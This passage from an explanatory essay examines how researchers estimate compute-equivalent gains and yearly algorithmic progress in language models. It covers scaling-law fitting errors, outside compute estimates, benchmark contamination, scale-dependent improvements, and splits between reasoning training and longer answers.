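| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.999 | 320 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.998 | 130 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.993 | 64 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.998 | 52 |
| Tune the settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.997 | 31 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, out of their compute count. This omits roughly 10% of the compute for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was more than the optimal amount of training text for some of the small models, so they had to train for too long just to get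 past it. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because small models with small budgets had time for only a few hundred training steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule, but correcting it changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the results finally agreed under a constant learning rate. The actual causes all affected small models most, and Porian and colleagues note that their effects would fade at larger scale.

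The fit looked excellent at every step, with an R² above 0.99. The first interval, 0.82 to 0.85, is narrow but far from the final answer. It correctly described how precisely those runs determined the exponent under a setup that was wrong.

Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets and hardly changed it at large ones. Poor training had therefore made the curve of loss against compute too steep. Undercounting the small models' compute stretched the lower end of the curve and made it too shallow. These two errors happened to cancel, so the original and fully corrected loss curves are almost the same, even though the corrections greatly changed the recommended model size.

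Some mistakes flatten the curve instead. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowers the loss more as compute grows, so leaving it out hurts the largest models most. If leaving it out lowered the scores of the three baseline models in the running example by zero, one and two points, the slope would fall to 8 and the ratio would rise to about 510. Checking the fit against a larger held-out run may expose such problems. Of the setups Porian and colleagues tested, only the tuned one had losses that a power law with a floor extrapolated well.

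Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, simulated models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues used, and left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. Without them, the best model size no longer follows a power law in compute, but a power law fitted over that range still looks reasonable and has an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

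Porian and colleagues point out that this explanation leaves out the long warmup, which may be why it yields Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted exponent rather than the original 0.88. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. They judged how well the law predicted loss, which is less sensitive to the count than the recommended model size is.

### Where outside compute figures come from

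Researchers know how much compute their own experiments used, but outsiders have to estimate it for most commercial models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the group's database of AI models, describes three ways to do this when the developer has not published a figure.

Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. If those are unknown, it multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. For example, OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation is typically 30–50% for large runs, so this assumption can change the estimate by a factor of 1.7. The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips run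 faster at lower precision.

When both kinds of detail are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits sigmoids of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the scores of the model in question.

The database grades its figures by confidence. The 90% intervals extend in each direction by a factor of about 3 for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the worst. GPT-4 has the worst grade because its estimate relies on second-hand reports.

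The errors can also be mostly in one direction. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, then lowered an earlier estimate for some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had made a similar correction before, when it contacted the writer Ethan Mollick to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

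Nesov explained the revision in a reply to backslashN. The earlier estimate assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, this gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Both sets of assumptions had seemed plausible, but the results differ by about a factor of four. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit the disclosed limit, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

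### A threefold error in one point

Suppose the true baseline compute in the running example is still 1, 10 and 100 units, but the researcher's figure for one model is wrong by a factor of three. The scores are all correct.

| Wrong figure | Slope (points per order of magnitude) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 200 |
| Largest model recorded as 300 units | 7.1 | 1,100 |
| Largest model recorded as 33 units | 11.6 | 42 |
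| Smallest model recorded as 3 units | 11.3 | 97 |
| Smallest model recorded as 0.33 units | 7.2 | 500 |
| Middle model recorded as 30 units | 8.5 | 390 |
| Middle model recorded as 3.3 units | 8.2 | 230 |

An error within the range Epoch AI allows for its best grade can therefore multiply or divide the ratio by about five. A threefold error in the new method's compute changes the ratio by only a factor of three. If outsiders overestimate the compute of all of one company's models by the same factor, comparisons within that company are unaffected. But if they overestimate the largest models most, the slope will be too shallow and large ratios will be too high.

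Even purely random errors in compute flatten the curve on average. They spread the points out horizontally without changing the scores, so the same rise in performance appears to need more compute. If the errors are independent of the true values, then with many models

average fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true logarithms of compute and E is the variance of the errors. With many models spread like the three in the example, V is about 0.67. Errors typical of Epoch AI's best grade would reduce the slope from 9 to 8.0 and raise the ratio to about 390. Errors typical of the middle grade would reduce it to 5.8 and raise the ratio to about 3,700. Adding more models with equally poor compute figures would only make the wrong slope look more precise.

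Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores cause a different problem. Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a study of trends in China. It warns against using such figures to analyze how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Suppose a fourth baseline model scores 62%, and the researcher reads its compute off the fitted line. The new point lies exactly on the line, so the slope stays at 9. But the slope's 95% margin shrinks from 7.3 points to 1.3, although the researcher has learned nothing about how compute affects scores.

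### Models from different families

To get more points, researchers often combine models from different companies or years. Newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, but researchers who fit a line through them attribute the whole improvement to compute.

Suppose the three baseline models came out a year apart, each with ten times the compute of the last, and each year's improvements in data and methods were worth a threefold increase in compute. The scores would then be 40%, 54.3% and 66.6% instead of 40%, 50% and 58%, and the slope would be 13.3 instead of 9. The new method's 70% at 10 units would give a ratio of about 17. The correct ratio is still 200 against the oldest recipe and 22 against the newest. The line fitted to the three scores gives neither ratio because each model was trained with a different recipe.

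Adding release date to the fit doesn't help in this example, because date and compute rise in lockstep and the fit can't separate their effects. The researcher needs models that break this pattern, such as several sizes released together or an old recipe retrained with more compute. If each family has at least two sizes, the researcher can fit a separate starting level for each family and estimate a shared slope from the differences within families.

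When compute does not grow in step with improvements in methods, the distortion can be much larger. Scores on Anthropic's capability index rose ten points from the first to the last of the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical pretraining loss. If the last had used 50% more training compute than the first, a line through the two would rise 57 points per order of magnitude of compute, and most of that slope would come from changes in later training. The line can also slope downwards if a better model used less compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

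Even models with the same name and consecutive version numbers may not form a scaling ladder. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining existing models instead of starting from scratch for each release. Some versions would then have trained on more text than is optimal for their size, so the points would differ in training efficiency as well as total compute.

### Leaked test questions

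Test contamination occurs when benchmark questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. If a fraction q of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, a true score of s becomes (1 − q) × s + q.

If every model in a comparison benefits in this way, the ratio doesn't change, because the gap and the slope shrink by the same percentage. Uneven contamination can distort the ratio. A large model may retain questions that a small one doesn't, and a newer model may have trained on web pages that didn't exist when its predecessor was made.

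In the running example, suppose 5% of the questions leaked and only the largest baseline model has memorized them. Its score rises from 58% to 60.1%, and the ratio falls from 200 to about 97. If only the new method has memorized them, its score rises from 70% to 71.5% and the ratio rises to about 290. Testing all the models on questions written after the newest model finished training avoids the problem.

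## Why the ratio depends on scale, and what this does to estimates of algorithmic progress

Even with well-tuned models, exact compute figures and clean test questions, a new method may not have a single compute ratio. On a logarithmic compute axis, the ratio appears as the horizontal distance between the baseline's curve and the new method's. If the curves aren't parallel, that distance changes with scale, and a ratio measured on small models will be wrong for large ones.

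### Parallel and non-parallel lines

Suppose the baseline scores a + b × log₁₀(C) with training compute C, and the new method scores a′ + b′ × log₁₀(C). Dividing the gap between them by the baseline's slope gives

compute ratio = 10^((a′ − a)/b) × C^(b′/b − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the second factor is one and the ratio is constant. If the new method's line is steeper, the ratio grows as a power of compute. If it is shallower, the ratio shrinks and eventually falls below one.

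The new method in the running example has only one measurement, 70% at 10 units, so its slope is unknown. The baseline's slope is 9 points per order of magnitude. The table shows three possible slopes for the new method.

| New method's slope | Ratio at 1 unit | Ratio at 10 units | Ratio at 100 units | Saving when matching the baseline at 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 430 | 200 | 92 | 2,800 |
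| 9 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 92 | 200 | 430 | 53 |

The last column shows how much less compute the new method needs to match the 49.3% that the baseline's line gives at 10 units, whereas the ratio of 200 is how much more compute the baseline would need to match the new method's 70%. Calculating it means dividing the same 20.7-point gap by the new method's slope instead of the baseline's. With parallel lines, both figures are 200. If the new method's slope is 12, it needs only 53 times less compute, although the baseline would still need 200 times more. Both figures are correct, because they compare the methods at different scores.

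The same applies to loss curves with a shared floor, where the exponent α takes the place of the slope.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The best-studied example compares the Transformer, used in nearly all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which it began to replace in 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the most compute-efficient results above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

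The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the curves move apart as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

The researchers also trained a "Retro Transformer", which reverses four changes developers have made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. Its published fit gives very different answers to the two questions from the worked example at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. An LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Retro Transformer trained with that budget, but a Retro Transformer would need only about 230 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with that budget.

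To measure smaller improvements, the researchers changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation layers in front of each main block was worth a factor of 1.87, and using AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer was worth 1.67. A newer way of encoding word positions was worth 1.44, a newer activation function 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule less than 5%. These gains did not multiply. Based on the separate results, the four changes reversed in the Retro Transformer should have been worth 3.55 together, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. This supports Davidson and colleagues' suspicion that combined improvements are worth less than the product of their separate gains.

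### How much of the progress depends on scale

A second scale-dependent improvement was the change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. *On the Origin* calculates the gain from this change without new training runs. It assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct, finds the loss of a model of the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and then finds how much compute a model sized by the newer advice needs to reach the same loss. The resulting ratio is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and more than 40 at 10²⁵. These figures depend on the original Chinchilla fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and on the assumption that developers followed each piece of advice.

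Adding everything up at 2023 compute, the researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Improvement | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan and colleagues' advice | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements assumed to be the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20. Most of the measured progress therefore went to developers whose compute budgets were growing.

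The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The fits cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute, and the researchers extrapolated them across about five more. R² was at least 0.98 and the confidence intervals for the exponents were no wider than ±0.001, but those intervals don't account for tuning errors. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The researchers also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap with Transformers.

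The estimate in the third row could be too low. It includes a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts layers, which the researchers took from other studies and assumed to be constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

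Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose developers train Transformers with expert layers on compute budgets that grow about fourfold each year, without inventing anything new. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays fixed at 2 times that of ordinary Transformers.

### An advantage that may shrink

Improvements can also lose value as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual baseline. The fastest ones, such as Muon and Soap, process the parameters of a layer as a matrix, while AdamW treats each parameter separately. The paper measured the gain in training text instead of compute, using a curve fitted to AdamW's losses at each model size.

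The gain was at most 1.4 for models with 0.1 billion parameters and fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. For a given model size, the gain grew with longer training, so a ratio for one model size is incomplete without the length of training. Soap overtook Muon when models trained on at least eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

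Earlier papers had reported twofold speedups for several of these optimizers. Wen and colleagues attribute many of those results to a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that several of those papers had used made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Tuning might also explain the decline with size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* tested Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) for model size, using rules suited to each optimizer, the gain stayed near 1.4 across these sizes. When they kept both settings constant as the models grew, the gain quickly vanished. With rules that work well for AdamW, Muon's gain was below 1.1 at the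 largest size.

This doesn't fully settle the question. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer extensively up to about 0.5 billion parameters, and the gain fell from 1.4 to about 1.3 within that range. They extrapolated the best settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Poor settings for Muon could therefore explain the last part of the decline more easily than the first. The studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of text. With a loss exponent of 0.05, the difference between a gain of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is about 1% of the loss, so small tuning errors can change whether the curves look parallel.

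### From ratios to yearly rates

Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more valuable every year:

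loss = A / (N^α × e^(p × t)) + B / (D^β × e^(q × t))

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is the time in years, and p and q set the rate of progress. The preferred model has no floor, because the data could not determine one well. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a fall of about 2.8-fold a year (1.8 to 5.3).

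Under the formula, a year of progress is worth the same factor at every scale. The researchers also tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted held-out models about as well, so data from more than two hundred models were not enough to determine whether the curves had stayed parallel.

*On the Origin* offers another explanation for much of the trend. Over the whole period, the fitted rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. The paper's reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, mostly from improvements that became more valuable as compute grew. Using an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling times are about 7 and 13 months, respectively.

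### The sixfold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress in benchmark performance instead of loss. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then described each model by

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the slope, which they assumed to be the same for every model, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). This is the same division of a gap by a slope as in the running example, but with natural logarithms.

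The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6. But k was only 0.12 for the Llama 3.1 family, against 0.18 and 0.20 for the older two, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of about 20. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways, because the divisor is smaller and because less of the rise in capability is attributed to compute, which leaves more for b. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the 95% intervals extend from 1 to 50.

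They also tried other methods on the same data:

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from three Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Same slope, models with the highest b | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
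| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

The estimates that use the slope from all models have the narrowest ranges but are biased downwards, because a line through models with different recipes is too steep. The regression can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of release date. Ho and colleagues also note that better algorithms may have changed k, but they had too few models at very different amounts of compute to test this.

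### The 16-to-60-fold estimate

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate for 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of several levels on the index, the author selected the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The slope of the line gives the yearly rate for that level.

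The median rate across the levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and the average, using weights the author chose by judgement, was 57-fold. Each line passed through two to eight models. The steepest, at index level 45, used six models released within seven months and implied a 30,000-fold fall. Without that level, the weighted average would have been about 25-fold.

Short periods are a general problem for this method. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

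Several differences could explain why MIRI's estimate is higher than sixfold:

- **What each estimate measures.** MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. The sixfold estimate follows the most capable models and uses an assumed slope to separate compute from algorithms. If newer methods had steeper curves, the saving at an old level of capability would be smaller than the gain at the frontier, as in the worked example, so non-parallel curves of this kind would not explain MIRI's higher figure.
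- **Which models set the trend.** The catch-up method keeps the cheapest model at each level. If a compute estimate is too low by mistake, the model can set the trend, while one with an overestimate usually drops out. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because of a couple of wrong compute figures. The first model on each line is an exception, because it only has to be first. Grok 3 started the line at level 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute.
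- **Distillation.** Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's compute figure does not include the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, while MIRI's author included them because developers who are catching up really can learn from existing models. That makes sense for predicting how soon others will match a model, but it doesn't show that anyone could have built the first such model so cheaply. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, their estimate fell slightly, from 6 to 5, although developers often don't disclose distillation.
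- **What counts as compute.** The MIRI figures mostly cover pretraining, but the scores also benefit from later training and from long reasoning when the model answers.

### The dispute over the higher figure

One critic argued that the high rates came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. The author repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that removing two models still made a noticeable difference.

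More broadly, the critic objected that the results varied too much to be reliable. With only the most trustworthy compute figures, rates at different levels ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold a year. The author agreed that no particular figure deserved much confidence, but argued that most results were still well above threefold, and estimated 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The author also questioned whether the sixfold estimate had a better basis, since its slope came from only 12 models.

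This is a fair point about the slope, but both methods have little data. One depends on a slope from three families. The other depends on many short lines, whose slopes are not independent because the lines share models.

The critic also pointed out that newer models look more efficient than they are, because developers increasingly optimise for the benchmarks in such indexes and test questions leak into training data over time. Adding more models would not fix either problem. The author acknowledged these limitations.

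Directly comparing two of Alibaba's models, without fitting a line, gives some support for a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about 11 times less training compute. At a constant rate, the training compute needed for a given score would fall at least 47-fold a year. However, the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, so extra inference compute offset part of the saving in training.

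By the end of the exchange, the author and the critic had close forecasts of how much the training compute needed to score 65 on the index would fall in the year to September 2026. The author expected it to fall 20-fold, and the critic about 13-fold. The critic thought this measure would overstate true catch-up progress, but both expected much more than threefold.

These differences have large consequences for rules based on training compute. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, matching it in two years would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, 2.8 × 10²³ if it is sixfold, 3.9 × 10²² if it is 16-fold and 2.8 × 10²¹ if it is 60-fold. A legal cap on the size of training runs could also slow algorithmic progress itself. Forethought argues that such a cap would be more effective than earlier estimates implied if most improvements deliver their full value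 only in larger runs. The cap would also limit how much small models could gain by learning from larger ones.

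## Comparing reasoning models with models that answer directly

Reasoning models go through an extra stage of training and also write much longer answers. Expressing their improvement as a ratio of training compute attributes all of it to training, including any part that comes from the longer answers. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025). The paper estimates how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, would have needed to match the reasoning model o1.

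### The tenfold estimate

Ho and Berg collected training compute and benchmark scores for one company's models and fitted a sigmoid of score against pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match a reasoning model's score, then divided that estimate by the training compute of the model they took to be its base. For o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons longest, the ratio on GPQA Diamond was about 9.

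They also paired GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, and added two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and the harder OTIS Mock AIME. For Anthropic, they paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ratios for both companies were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

The usual definition of compute-equivalent gain divides by the improved model's own compute, not its base model's. Using it would make little difference here. Ho and Berg thought reasoning training had added less than 20% to total compute, so the gain would fall from 9 to no lower than 7.5.

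They don't report how many models they fitted for either company, or what limits they gave the sigmoid. Without this information, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 9. The sigmoid's lower limit matters on GPQA Diamond because guessing scores 25%. The range from 1 to 100 doesn't replace a confidence interval, because estimates for the same company and benchmark use the same curve and so share any error in it.

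Ho and Berg left out Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok because each family had too few data points for a good curve. Llama had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was also built on V3, which had been trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1. The baseline would already have contained some of the improvement, which would have made the ratio too low.

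The compute figures for the remaining two companies may also be unreliable. If Ho and Berg used the figures that Epoch AI had earlier inferred from the benchmark scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their calculation was partly circular.

### Which base model to use

OpenAI doesn't disclose which base model it used for each reasoning model. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* (2025), based on prices and knowledge cutoffs (the dates when the models' training data ends), is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and the o3 released in April 2025 on the newer GPT-4.1. The o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 was a different model, probably built on GPT-4o. It used about 100 times as much inference compute as the April version on a set of puzzles.

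Ho and Berg called o3 and GPT-4o their most speculative pair, and thought it a serious possibility that o3 started from GPT-4.1 instead. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review from Epoch AI, Ho added that o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. If either is true, some of the gain credited to reasoning came from a better starting model, and the ratio for o3 is too high.

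Substituting the right base model into the formula doesn't necessarily fix this, because the formula divides by the base model's compute and uses its score only to help fit the curve. In the running example, suppose the new method is reasoning training applied to a newer base model, which scores 55% at 10 units of compute when it answers directly. The ratio for the reasoning model's 70% is still 200. But the newer base model is 5.7 points above the baseline's line, which is equivalent to about 4.3 times as much compute, so reasoning accounts for a factor of only about 46. To separate the gain from reasoning from the gain from the newer base model, the researcher has to convert both models' scores into compute and divide the reasoning model's result by the base model's.

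The o3 ratio also reflects more reasoning training than o1 received, about ten times as much according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

For Claude, Ho and Berg assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training, because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. The two models had almost the same pretraining loss, according to figures Anthropic published in December 2026, which makes the assumption more plausible. The figures don't rule out other improvements after pretraining, which would also make the ratio for reasoning too high.

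### Problems with the baseline curve

Newer algorithms within the baseline family usually make the curve too steep, so the ratio comes out too low. Ho and Berg warn of this bias. If a newer model used less compute than an older one but scored higher, the curve is too shallow and the ratio comes out too high.

If the reasoning model outscores every model in the baseline family, the estimate also depends on how the curve continues beyond its top point, so it could be too high or too low. Ho and Berg note that for very large ratios the equivalent pretraining run could be impossible, because there isn't enough text for it.

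Comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 gives a rough check that doesn't require fitting a curve. AI Futures Project estimated, mainly from prices, that GPT-4.5 was about five times the size of GPT-4o. On AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, o1 outscored GPT-4.5. If o1 was built from GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 was trained on at least as much text as GPT-4o, then reasoning helped more on that test than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. Any better methods in GPT-4.5 would make this lower bound conservative. The size estimate is a guess, but the result is consistent with a ratio of around ten.

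### Longer answers

Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking increased its output by another 10 to 20 times. A ratio of training compute doesn't include this extra output. Versions of the same trained model with larger thinking budgets tended to have larger ratios, so the ratio depends on how much the researcher lets the model write.

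Reasoning is still an improvement in method. In discussing MIRI's catch-up estimate, the author compared reasoning to the adoption of the Transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress. But the author acknowledged that inference compute might substitute for training compute in a way that makes the comparison improper. A company pays for a better architecture once, while longer answers cost more every time someone uses the model.

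Ho and Berg used Claude to separate the two effects. They calculated one ratio for 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and another with it, both relative to 3.5 Sonnet. The ratio without extended thinking stands for training. Dividing the other ratio by it gives the part due to thinking time:

total ratio = training factor × thinking factor

The two factors were roughly equal. For a combined gain of 10x, each would be about 3.2x, which is half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

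The even split depends on the compute figure for 3.5 Sonnet, which cancels out of the thinking factor but not the training factor. Suppose the true factors are both 3.2, but the researcher's compute figure is twice the true value and the curve stays the same. The estimated total falls to 5 and the estimated training factor to 1.6, which makes training's share 28%. If the figure is half the true value, training's share rises to 62%.

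### Comparing models at equal length

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used the same pair of Claude models and the same data, but needed no figures for training compute. He plotted each score against the average number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a line through the results for 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets. He used the line to estimate what 3.7 Sonnet would score if its answers were as long as 3.5 Sonnet's. The difference between that estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training when answer length is held equal. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

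| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concluded that most of the gain came from inference. He pointed out that the gain from reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller if 3.7 Sonnet's base model was better than 3.5 Sonnet.

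These lines also have very few points. Ho and Berg's data included three thinking budgets and the version without extended thinking, so each line probably has four. Because 3.5 Sonnet wrote less than any version of 3.7 Sonnet, Ord had to extend the lines to between a half and a third of the length of their shortest answers. On Mock AIME, 3.5 Sonnet's score was so close to zero that a straight line was doubtful. Ord therefore tried sigmoids, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

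### Why the two splits differ

Much of the disagreement is about the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes without extended thinking. Ho and Berg effectively attribute the benefit of these tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to inference. On MATH level 5, accuracy rises 28 points along Ord's line over a roughly thirtyfold increase in length, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. Together with its 6-point lead at equal length, this puts 3.7 Sonnet 12 to 15 points ahead of 3.5 Sonnet before it uses extended thinking. That is 34% to 44% of the whole improvement, compared with the 18% that Ord attributes to training. If the version without extended thinking lies near the line, the choice of how to count those tokens explains at least half of the difference between Ord's figure and an even split.

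The units also differ, since Ho and Berg divide up the logarithm of a compute ratio while Ord divides up percentage points. Near the bottom of a sigmoid, the earliest points take the most compute to gain, so converting points to compute gives more weight to training on Mock AIME, where training supplied those points. The conversion gives more weight to thinking time near the top of a sigmoid, because the last points take the most compute there.

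Neither split measures what longer answers would have done for 3.5 Sonnet. Suppose that giving it thirty times as many tokens, perhaps through repeated attempts and a vote, would have raised its MATH score by 5 points. If longer answers were counted first, training would account for the other 29 of the 34 points, or 85%. Most of the improvement may need both, in which case the share given to each depends on which is counted first. Ord's order makes sense for predicting running costs, but it would be a poor guide to what happens if developers lengthen answers without reasoning training.

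Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes how far Ord's conclusion applies to recent progress more broadly. Models now complete tasks that take people longer, and longer tasks require more tokens. If the cost stays a constant fraction of what a person would charge, using more tokens doesn't bring AI closer to being too expensive to use. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but illustrates the argument with invented data. A reader suggested checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than the length of the tasks. The objection is weaker for Ord's three benchmarks, where the tasks did not get larger because both models answered the same questions.

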